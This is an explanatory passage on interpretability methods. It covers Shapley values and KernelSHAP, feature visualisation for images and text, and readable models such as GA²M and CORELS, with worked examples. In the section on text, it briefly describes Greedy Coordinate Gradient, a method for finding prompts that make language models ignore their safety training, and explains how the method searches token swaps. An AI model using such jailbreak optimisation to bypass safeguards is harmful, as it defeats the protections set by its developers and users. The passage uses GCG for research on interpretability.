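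That is evidence that the division seems fair, but not that it is faithful, because none of the conditions refers to how the model computes its output. The conditions also don't guarantee that a score predicts what the model would do if the feature changed, and a later impossibility theorem limits how well any such score can predict this.

### LIME's regression with different weights

Shapley values seem to have little to do with surrogates, since the formula only averages differences between outputs. But Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear regression like LIME's also produces them. Their method, KernelSHAP, follows LIME's recipe but drops the limit on the number of features and gives each subset of $s$ features the weight

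$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

This weight is infinite when $s$ is 0 or $M$, so the surrogate must match the model exactly when all the features are absent and when all are present. In the loan example, that fixes the starting value at 0.30 and the sum of the scores at 0.60. The two remaining patterns have equal weight, and the best fit to both gives scores of 0.35 for income and 0.25 for debt.

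| Features kept | Bank's model | LIME's surrogate | KernelSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0.90 | 0.867 | 0.90 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.567 | 0.65 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.30 |

Both surrogates use the same four queries and differ only in how they weight them. LIME gives more weight to income's effect when debt is present, whereas KernelSHAP weights its effects with and without debt equally. KernelSHAP's exact match at the two ends leads to errors of 0.15 in the middle rows, more than twice LIME's. Shapley values therefore do not imitate the model best overall, but they account for the whole gap and divide it by a stated rule.

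The two weightings differ more when there are more features. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a subset of one or nine features 70 times the weight of a subset of five, while LIME's weight falls as more features are missing. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared the two on a decision tree that used ten features and found that the choice of weighting could reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

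### The cost of trying every subset

An exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ features, which is four subsets for the loan example, about a million for 20 features and over a billion for 30. The simplest shortcut is to average each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders. The typical error halves each time the number of sampled orders quadruples.

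A regression uses each query to estimate every feature's score, whereas direct averaging uses it for at most two (*PolySHAP*, 2026). KernelSHAP can therefore work from a sample of subsets, and its estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows. The most effective refinement has been to query each sampled subset together with its complement, the features it leaves out. *PolySHAP* proves that this is equivalent to fitting a surrogate that also has terms for pairs of features, which explains why it helps so much.

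Later methods use more flexible surrogates. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the most effective estimators typically fit a structured surrogate to the model and report the surrogate's exact Shapley values. SHAP, the general name for Lundberg and Lee's approach, is therefore a surrogate method in practice as well as in theory.

Some variants are faster because they use the model's internal structure. TreeSHAP calculates exact values for collections of decision trees in a practical amount of time, but it needs access to the trees themselves.

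### What it means for a feature to be absent

The formula takes $v(S)$ as given, but most models can't run with an input missing, so missing inputs have to be replaced. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the three most popular ways to do this. The first uses a fixed baseline value. The second averages over values from the data, regardless of the person's other features, which gives marginal Shapley values. The third averages only over values that occur alongside the features still present, which gives conditional Shapley values.

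These can give different scores when features are correlated. The following case adapts an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). A model outputs 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else, and ignores whether they own a home. Half of applicants have a high income. In 90% of cases, applicants either have a high income and own a home, or have a lower income and rent. The prediction to be explained is for an applicant who has a high income and owns a home.

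| What replaces an absent feature | Income's score | Home ownership's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: low income, rents | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average given the features still present | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the last row, learning only that the applicant owns a home raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.90, because 90% of homeowners have a high income. Home ownership therefore adds 0.40 if it is revealed before income and nothing if it is revealed afterwards, an average of 0.20. With the fixed baseline, both scores would be zero if the baseline applicant had a high income, because there would be no difference between the two applicants' outputs to divide.

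Each row defines $v$ differently, but every row satisfies the fairness conditions, because they apply to whichever $v$ is chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason for choosing one version. The theorem can't decide between rows, but it does determine how to divide the gap once someone has defined absence. Lundberg and Lee themselves defined absence conditionally, as *shapr* (2025), a description of software for conditional Shapley values, points out. But their practical method assumes that features are independent, which gives the marginal version.

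Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it can give credit to features that the model never uses. An auditor checking a lending model could wrongly conclude that it uses a protected characteristic. Sundararajan and Najmi found this problem in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model ignored seven of them, but the conditional method gave those seven non-zero scores. The method also gives every feature the same score when measurements are so precise that none of a patient's values occurs anywhere else in the data, because each value alone then identifies the patient.

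The marginal version has a different weakness. It queries the model on combinations of features that may never occur. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also notes that the credit conditional scores spread between correlated features is sometimes useful, since it can reveal hidden dependencies.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application, and found that one version worked better for credit risk and another for biological discovery. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal values for explaining the model and conditional values for exploring relationships in the data. This favours the marginal or baseline version for explaining a closed model. Both need only queries and some reference inputs, while the conditional version also needs an estimate of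 how the features vary together, and its scores partly reflect that estimate.

### Measuring whether a model looked at the picture

Vision-language models answer questions about images, but they sometimes give the answer that the question alone suggests. Such a model may call a banana yellow when the one in the picture is visibly some other colour. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used Shapley values to measure this. Their features are the tokens of the question and regions of the image, and they define the value of a subset as

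$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_{\emptyset}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's probability for each answer given only the text, $p_S$ is its probability given only the features in $S$, and $p_{\emptyset}$ is its probability with every feature removed. KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A positive Shapley value means that a feature moves the model towards its text-only answer. The researchers average the question's Shapley values, then subtract a term that includes the image's effect only if it moves the model away from that answer. The result is high when the answer depends mainly on the question.

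Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine models on a benchmark whose images contradict common sense, collecting 7,578 answers. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The score separated wrong answers from right ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.835, where 0.5 is chance. However, this benchmark favours the score, because the common-sense answer tends to be wrong for these images. On two sets of more ordinary questions, the ROC-AUC for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, was only 0.631 and 0.640. The researchers expected this, since models also make mistakes for other reasons, such as misperceiving an object. They add that a high score isn't a problem when a question can be answered from the text.

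Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning eight models with an extra penalty for a high score and comparing them with copies trained the same way without it. With the penalty, accuracy on the benchmark was 4.5 percentage points higher on average, and seven of the eight models improved. The calculation was the same as in the loan example, with the question and the image as the two features. It took four runs of the model per example: with both features, the question only, the image only and neither.

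Scores for individual tokens take much longer to compute. KernelSHAP took 23.37 seconds per example with 1,500 subsets. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network, Seq2SHAP, to predict the scores in 0.13 seconds, about 187 times faster. The overall bias scores it produced correlated with KernelSHAP's at about 0.99. Although the quantity they measure concerns only inputs and outputs, their fast method requires access to the vision-language model's internals, because Seq2SHAP uses the model's activations and the researchers remove features by blocking the model's attention to them.

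### Sharing credit among search sources

AI search tools read several web pages and write one answer, which leaves people with less reason to visit the pages. If search companies are to pay publishers for their contributions, they need a way to divide the credit. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) treats the retrieved sources as the players. The direct method is to generate a new answer from every subset of sources and have a language model grade each one, which takes 64 answers for six sources. The grades are also unreliable. Two answers that people would consider equivalent got average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

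MaxShapley avoids this by choosing a $v$ that is easy to divide. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a subset of sources is the sum of its highest ratings for each point. As in the example of the three men, only the best result counts, so sorting the ratings is enough to calculate exact Shapley values.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three collections. Each question had six sources that two people had labelled as relevant or not. On one collection, MuSiQUE, the overlap between MaxShapley's top sources and the relevant ones was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens the full calculation needed, while KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many as MaxShapley for similar quality. On the messier MS MARCO questions, MaxShapley's ranking agreed only moderately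 with the ranking from the full calculation.

MaxShapley needs less computation because it doesn't rerun the search model with sources removed, but this means it can't show whether a source influenced the answer. If the model wrote a fact from memory, a page that stated the same fact would still get credit. That may be acceptable for paying publishers, but ContextCite comes closer to explaining the model because it does remove sources.

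### Scoring words and risks in financial text

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, applied the baseline version to language models that read financial text. In one example that can be checked by hand, they gave a classifier the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" and deleted "AI", "lending" or both.

| Words kept | Probability of "technology" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 |
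| "AI" only | 0.82 |
| "lending" only | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.24 |

"AI" scores about 0.55 and "lending" about −0.22, which together account for the rise from 0.24 to 0.56. The same method helped to diagnose a mistake in which the classifier gave a hedge fund a 64% probability of being a technology company. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored 0.50, while "trading strategies" scored almost zero.

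For longer documents, Chen and Guo asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. They treated each section of risks as one feature, used an empty text as the baseline and averaged 30 runs. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 scored 10.0, of which credit risks contributed 4.04 and market and liquidity risks 2.75. For the shoe company Crocs, they used the previous year's report as the baseline, so the scores measured what had changed. Financial and accounting risks added 2.80 after Crocs took on debt to buy another brand, while economic risks subtracted 0.70 as the pandemic eased.

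The Silicon Valley Bank result is weak evidence that the ratings identify real risks. Chen and Guo regard it as reasonable because the bank collapsed in March 2023, but ChatGPT-5.2 came out years later and may have recognised the bank. Chen and Guo also attribute the collapse to rising interest rates and a run on deposits, yet credit risks got the highest score. Wells Fargo's report for 2024 also scored 10.0. The Shapley values divided both totals consistently, with narrow margins of error over the 30 runs, but they could not show whether either bank deserved a 10.

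## The case for showing the inputs a model responds to most

LIME and Shapley values score the features of an input that someone has supplied. Chen and Guo, for example, could measure how much credit risks added to a bank's rating because they had already chosen credit risks as a feature. Feature visualisation starts from a unit in the model and searches for an input that the unit responds to strongly. Researchers can then see patterns in that input that they had not thought to test for.

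Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed the method because researchers could see what a unit responded to only if it was in a network's first layer. A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights form a picture, often of an edge or a pen stroke. Units in higher layers take their input from other units, so their weights don't correspond to pixels. Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the input that activates such a unit most would be a good first approximation of what it does. They searched for this input and called the method activation maximisation.

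In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert also argue that generating an input by search can help separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show zebras on grass, the unit may respond to stripes, zebras or grass, and we can't tell which from the photographs alone. A search that starts from noise should add grass only if grass raises the activation. An investigator can also search for an input that activates two units together. Combining a "black and white" unit with a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic.

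### From noise to a picture

The search looks for the input

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bigl[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural inputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It begins with an image of random noise. The search then follows the gradient, moving every pixel a small step in the direction that helps:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

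Here $\eta$ is the step size. The search repeats this update until the activation stops rising. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that training a network involves much the same calculation, except that training adjusts the weights, while this search keeps them fixed and adjusts the image. A fixed limit can replace the penalty. For example, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its overall size matched that of the average training image.

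A unit with two inputs and an activation of $3x_1 + 4x_2$ shows what the search produces. The input vector is limited to a length of at most 1, because otherwise the activation could grow forever and the search would never end. The gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere. The search starts from $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the activation is 0, and adds 0.1 times the gradient to reach $(1.1, -0.2)$. This vector is too long, so the search shrinks it to length 1, which gives about $(0.98, -0.18)$ and an activation of 2.24. The next three steps raise the activation to 3.64, 4.36 and 4.71, and the search settles at $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the activation is 5.

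That answer is the unit's weights divided by their length, so the picture is the unit's template. A penalty on the squared length, with $\lambda = 2.5$, would give the same result.

A unit deep in a network has no single template, because its gradient changes with the image, and a search for the input that activates it most can reach different peaks from different starting points. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit in networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. The patterns for some third-layer units in the digit networks resembled digits, and each pattern activated mainly its own unit. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, the search no longer converged on one pattern.

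The choice of $a(x)$ also affects the resulting picture. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a search can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of every other class. That may be why Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the class score instead.

### Why the search gives noise, and what removes it

With no constraint on the image, the search in a modern image network usually ends in something that looks like television static but activates the unit strongly. Part of the reason is that many small changes add up. Suppose a unit depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the helpful direction raises the activation by 10. This works even if neighbouring pixels don't change together as they would in a picture of an object.

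The design of image networks also contributes to the noise. Many of their layers skip positions or keep one value from each small block of the image, which gives neighbouring pixels unequal gradients in a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* names this as an important cause but says researchers don't fully understand the effect. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail.

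The unit does respond to this noise, so removing it leaves out some of the unit's behaviour. The reason to remove it is that such inputs hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at each step. This suppresses fine noise but also real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. Shapes that the unit detects anywhere in the image still activate it, but noise that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to five degrees, over 2,560 steps. They also adjusted the strengths of wave patterns that add up to an image, instead of adjusting individual pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine detail didn't dominate.

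Researchers often combine these remedies. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) got clearer pictures by using several at once, and *SALVE* (2025) still uses a neighbouring-pixel penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. Its newer targets come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature or latent, stands for one concept, unlike a single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated ones.

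A stronger remedy is to use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so it can produce only pictures that the generator can make. This method produces the most lifelike visualisations, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the model under study and which from the generator.

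Methods from 2023 onwards try to produce natural images while keeping control over where the content comes from. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of each wave pattern and searches only over the waves' positions, as *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains. This constrains the image less than a generator does, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues found in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that noise often remained. DiffExplainer searches for a prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating pictures. Zhou and colleagues object that many features are hard to put into words, so a prompt may not be able to describe them.

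They also object to looking for a single best image, because the most extreme input may be unlike anything the unit normally responds to. They would rather draw several images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely an image is among natural images and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. If $\beta$ is 1, an activation 2 points higher multiplies an image's relative likelihood by about 7.4. Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS also nudges the image in the direction that raises the feature's activation.

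Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, after adjusting each method to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept.

| Method | What keeps the images natural | Average activation | People's rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Fixed wave strengths | 16.51 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | An image generator, controlled by a prompt | 15.34 | 1.95 |
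| EnergyDPS | An image generator, controlled by the feature's gradient | 16.20 | 2.92 |

EnergyDPS clearly did best, though it is slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation. The ratings measure whether people saw a clear concept, not whether it was the right one, and a good generator can make almost anything look coherent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

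### Dumbbells with arms attached

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported the best-known discovery from feature visualisation in a Google blog post, *Inceptionism*. They started with noise and searched for images of various classes. The search for "banana" worked poorly until they required the image to have some of the statistics of natural photographs, such as similar values in neighbouring pixels. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

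As with the patient ID number, an accuracy test could miss this if most of the test photographs also showed someone lifting the dumbbell. LIME might have revealed it, but only if someone had picked a suitable photograph and the arm had been in a separate patch. The search didn't require a photograph or any prior suspicion about arms.

The evidence is more convincing because the constraint is weak. Favouring similar neighbouring pixels can't produce an arm, so the arms must have come from the classifier. If Mordvintsev and colleagues had used an image generator trained on photographs of weightlifters, the arms could have come from the generator instead.

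The images suggest that arms raise the dumbbell score, but they don't show by how much, or whether the network would recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm, but their post doesn't report checking them.

### Several pictures, and real ones

A clear visualisation may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images at once, adding a diversity term that penalises images for resembling each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Another unit responded to many kinds of ball, and a third to cats, foxes and cars.

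The diversity term can also mislead because it rewards differences of any kind. It sometimes adds irrelevant details, such as eyes, or makes the images differ in unnatural ways.

Dataset examples are a simpler way to see a unit's range. The investigator runs a large collection of real inputs through the model, records the unit's activation for each one and looks at the inputs that produced the highest activations. Georgia Tech's deep learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*, teaches this with a channel that produces a 13 by 13 grid of activations. Each image therefore gives 169 activations, and the investigator can crop out the patches that produced the largest. The method needs no gradients, penalty or step size, and the results can't contain artefacts of a search.

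Real inputs can also show what activates a unit moderately, whereas a search normally returns only extremes. Olah and colleagues used dataset examples to check their new interpretation of the fur unit. The examples broadly confirmed it, and one was a spoon with a colour and texture close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

Erhan and colleagues had considered this method first and found it unsatisfying. Someone has to decide how many examples to keep and work out what they have in common, and it is hard to see which part of each example matters. The collection may also lack the most revealing inputs. The two methods work best together, because researchers can use the search to form a hypothesis about what the unit responds to and then test it on real inputs. Neither method shows how the unit treats ordinary inputs, which other researchers have tested directly.

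### Searching without gradients

Neuroscientists can't compute gradients for a living neuron, so they traditionally picked images by hand, guided by theories about what a brain region responds to. This can fail badly, because one neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, as *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used the neurons' firing to choose the images instead. Their system, XDream, which Xiao and Kreiman also tested on artificial networks, had an image generator that turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images. Each experiment began with 40 images of random grey textures, which a macaque saw for a tenth of a second each. A genetic algorithm then kept the ten lists whose images had produced the most firing and made 30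 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the lists from that round. This continued for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments on six monkeys, and in 45 of them the neurons' response to the generated images rose significantly. The strongest responses to generated and to natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of those the generated image produced the stronger response.

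For one neuron, the algorithm repeatedly generated a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots, in runs on different days. When the researchers later tested the neuron on 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that drew the strongest responses showed a monkey's head and torso. Another recording site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown than to any generated image. The images generated for that site came to resemble the caretaker, although the algorithm had no access to the photographs. For other neurons, the algorithm generated patterns that fitted no obvious category and that a researcher choosing images by hand would have been unlikely to try.

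On an artificial network, researchers can compare the search with a much larger set of photographs. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) report in *XDream* that the search reached an activation of 72.42 for the "goldfish" output unit, while the best of 10,000 random photographs, the same number of images as the search had used, reached only 30.67. XDream also beat the best of more than 1.4 million photographs for most units in several other networks, except in the early layers of two of them. Different random starts gave similar activations but different pictures. In later layers, blending two of these pictures usually gave a weaker response than either one, so a unit's response may have several separate peaks.

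This black-box form of feature visualisation depends heavily on the generator. Without it, a genetic algorithm would have to search raw pixels, where almost every change is noise.

### Why text is harder

A search can change an image in small steps, such as brightening a pixel by 1%, but text is made of discrete tokens that can only be swapped for one another. Language models represent each token as an embedding, and researchers have tried searching over embeddings instead. The search then ends at an embedding that matches no token, and the nearest real token may barely activate the unit. Trying every prompt is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens.

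Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method built to find prompts that make language models ignore their safety training, gets around this by using the gradient only to shortlist changes to the prompt. The gradient roughly estimates how much each possible one-token change would help. GCG then measures the real effect of a sample of the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

The resulting prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

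$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $f(t)$ is the unit's activation for the prompt $t$, and the sum adds up how improbable each of the prompt's $n$ tokens is, given the tokens before it. The objective has the same form as the one for images. The best value of $\lambda$ varies from unit to unit, so the method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), improves eight prompts at once, each with a different value. It tries 32 changes to each prompt in each of 300 rounds, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

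Thompson and colleagues studied the language model Pythia-12B and found a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." It also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish "ejemplo", and it responds especially strongly to odd combinations such as "ie for example". Someone would have to scan a great deal of ordinary text to find these. At the same level of fluency, their search for prompts that activate the neuron produced activations 1 to 1.5 points higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text. However, many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below 5.

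EPO doesn't always do better than scanning real text. For random combinations of activations, scanning 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO when EPO was limited to fairly fluent prompts. For a neuron in an early layer, EPO found strongly activating prompts, but Thompson and colleagues still couldn't work out what the prompts had in common.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces two versions of EPO to help it escape dead ends, where no single-token change improves the prompt. One version periodically has GPT-4o rewrite the prompts. The other, called inpainting, keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second model rewrite most of the rest. Graham and colleagues tested both versions on 205 sparse autoencoder features, counting only reasonably fluent prompts. They also had GPT-4o write prompts directly, given a description of each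 feature and the dataset examples that activated it most strongly.

| Method | Uses gradients | Features on which it beat the strongest dataset example |
|---|---|---|
| EPO with inpainting | Yes | 96.9% |
| EPO | Yes | 95.1% |
| EPO with GPT-4o rewriting | Yes | 94.9% |
| GCG | Yes | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o writing prompts directly | No | 17.3% |

Some of the prompts also corrected existing interpretations. One feature's dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations with famous people from the past. Another feature mostly responded to the number "1", but its published description had misled GPT-4o.

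The table makes gradients look more important than they are, because GPT-4o wrote its prompts without access to the activations they produced. BEAST uses those activations but no gradients. It extends many prompts one token at a time, choosing from tokens the model rates as likely, and keeps the prompts with the highest activations. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) compared BEAST with GCG on 486 features of the small language model Gemma 2 2B, and BEAST won on 43.6% of them. The paper also reports that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of swapping a token, because it describes a tiny change and a swap is a large one.

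The paper's own method, ADAPT, starts with a search like BEAST's, then improves the prompts with GCG-style swaps and with tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps separate groups of prompts so that they don't all converge on one solution. It reached higher activations than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. It can also combine features. For one that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character).

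EPO did worse than GCG in these tests, the reverse of Graham and colleagues' result, probably because Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of how fluent or garbled the prompts were. They also questioned whether fluency helps people understand a feature. Three raters, one of whom co-wrote the paper, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference, while ADAPT's prompts got better ratings. GCG prompts that activated a feature more strongly were generally easier to interpret, even when they were gibberish. But the raters could also see an explanation of the feature and its dataset examples, which makes a pattern much easier to spot among garbled words.

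### One unit, or one input

A saliency map concerns one input, not a unit in general. Occlusion is the simplest way to make one, and it requires only black-box access. The investigator covers one part of a photograph with a grey square, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this for each remaining part. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and a square of 32 by 32 require 49 queries. If the score for "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when the square covers the muzzle, but only to 0.88 when it covers some grass, the map marks the muzzle as important.

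The two-input unit from earlier shows how far a visualisation and a saliency map can differ. Its visualisation is always $(0.6, 0.8)$, in which the second input is larger because it has the larger weight. But for the input $(1, 0.1)$, the first input contributes far more to the activation of 3.4. Setting the first to zero lowers the activation by 3, while setting the second to zero lowers it by only 0.4.

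Like other attributions, an occlusion map depends on the baseline. In a photograph of two dogs, covering either one may barely change the score because the other is still visible. Occlusion can still test what a visualisation suggests. With the dumbbell network, an investigator could cover the arm in photographs of weightlifters and measure how much of the dumbbell score remained.

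## The case for explanations that come from the computation itself

Covering the arm in photographs of weightlifters would show how much the dumbbell score depends on the arm, but not how the network turns an arm into a higher score. LIME, Shapley values and feature visualisation share this limit, because each relates inputs to a number the model produces and leaves out the steps between them.

Some researchers think an explanation has to come from the steps of the model's own computation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to build models whose steps people can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to work out what the parts of existing networks do.

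### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models also rests on the pneumonia case that Lipton used as an example. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the original project, from the mid-1990s. Its aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

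The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule reflected the intensive care these patients usually received. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might classify them as safe to send home. The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

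Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model, called a GA²M:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $g$ converts the predicted probability to a scale on which effects add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model, based on data from 14,199 patients, had 46 curves and 10 heat maps. The researchers also tested the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

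| Model | ROC-AUC, pneumonia | ROC-AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA²M was the most accurate model on the first task and almost tied for first on the second. It had learned the asthma pattern again, and its curves showed similar drops in risk for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert could delete any of these terms or redraw its curve.

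Queries could also have revealed the asthma effect, but the readable model displays every term, including those that nobody thought to test. The display doesn't show which terms are dangerous, because that depends on how people will use the model. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under ordinary care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

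### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a readable surrogate that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, while any other surrogate is wrong about the model in some cases. If a surrogate disagrees with the model 10% of the time, someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

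This objection is strong against a single global surrogate, such as a TREPAN tree, but weaker against a local surrogate that comes with a measure of its fit, because users can discard explanations that fit badly.

Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear surrogate could have used race to approximate a curve it could not otherwise represent. She prefers to call such results "summaries of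 predictions" rather than explanations.

The COMPAS example applies best to surrogates fitted to existing records. LIME is less prone to this error because it queries the model on altered inputs. If the model ignored race, changing only a defendant's recorded race wouldn't change the score.

Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used as evidence, but not why that evidence favours a dog over a flute.

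Rudin also points to practical problems that a separate explanation doesn't solve. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves, and some may not know that. It also uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. A short, published formula would make both problems easier to notice.

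COMPAS is closed for legal rather than technical reasons. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues objected that no short list of rules could judge the sentiment of a sentence accurately. Rudin's reply is mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. With data like these, she argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her example is a model from an algorithm called CORELS, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these rules applies:

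- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions to COMPAS. CORELS finds a list of rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

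where $n$ is the number of training examples and size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS rules out most of them mathematically and found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

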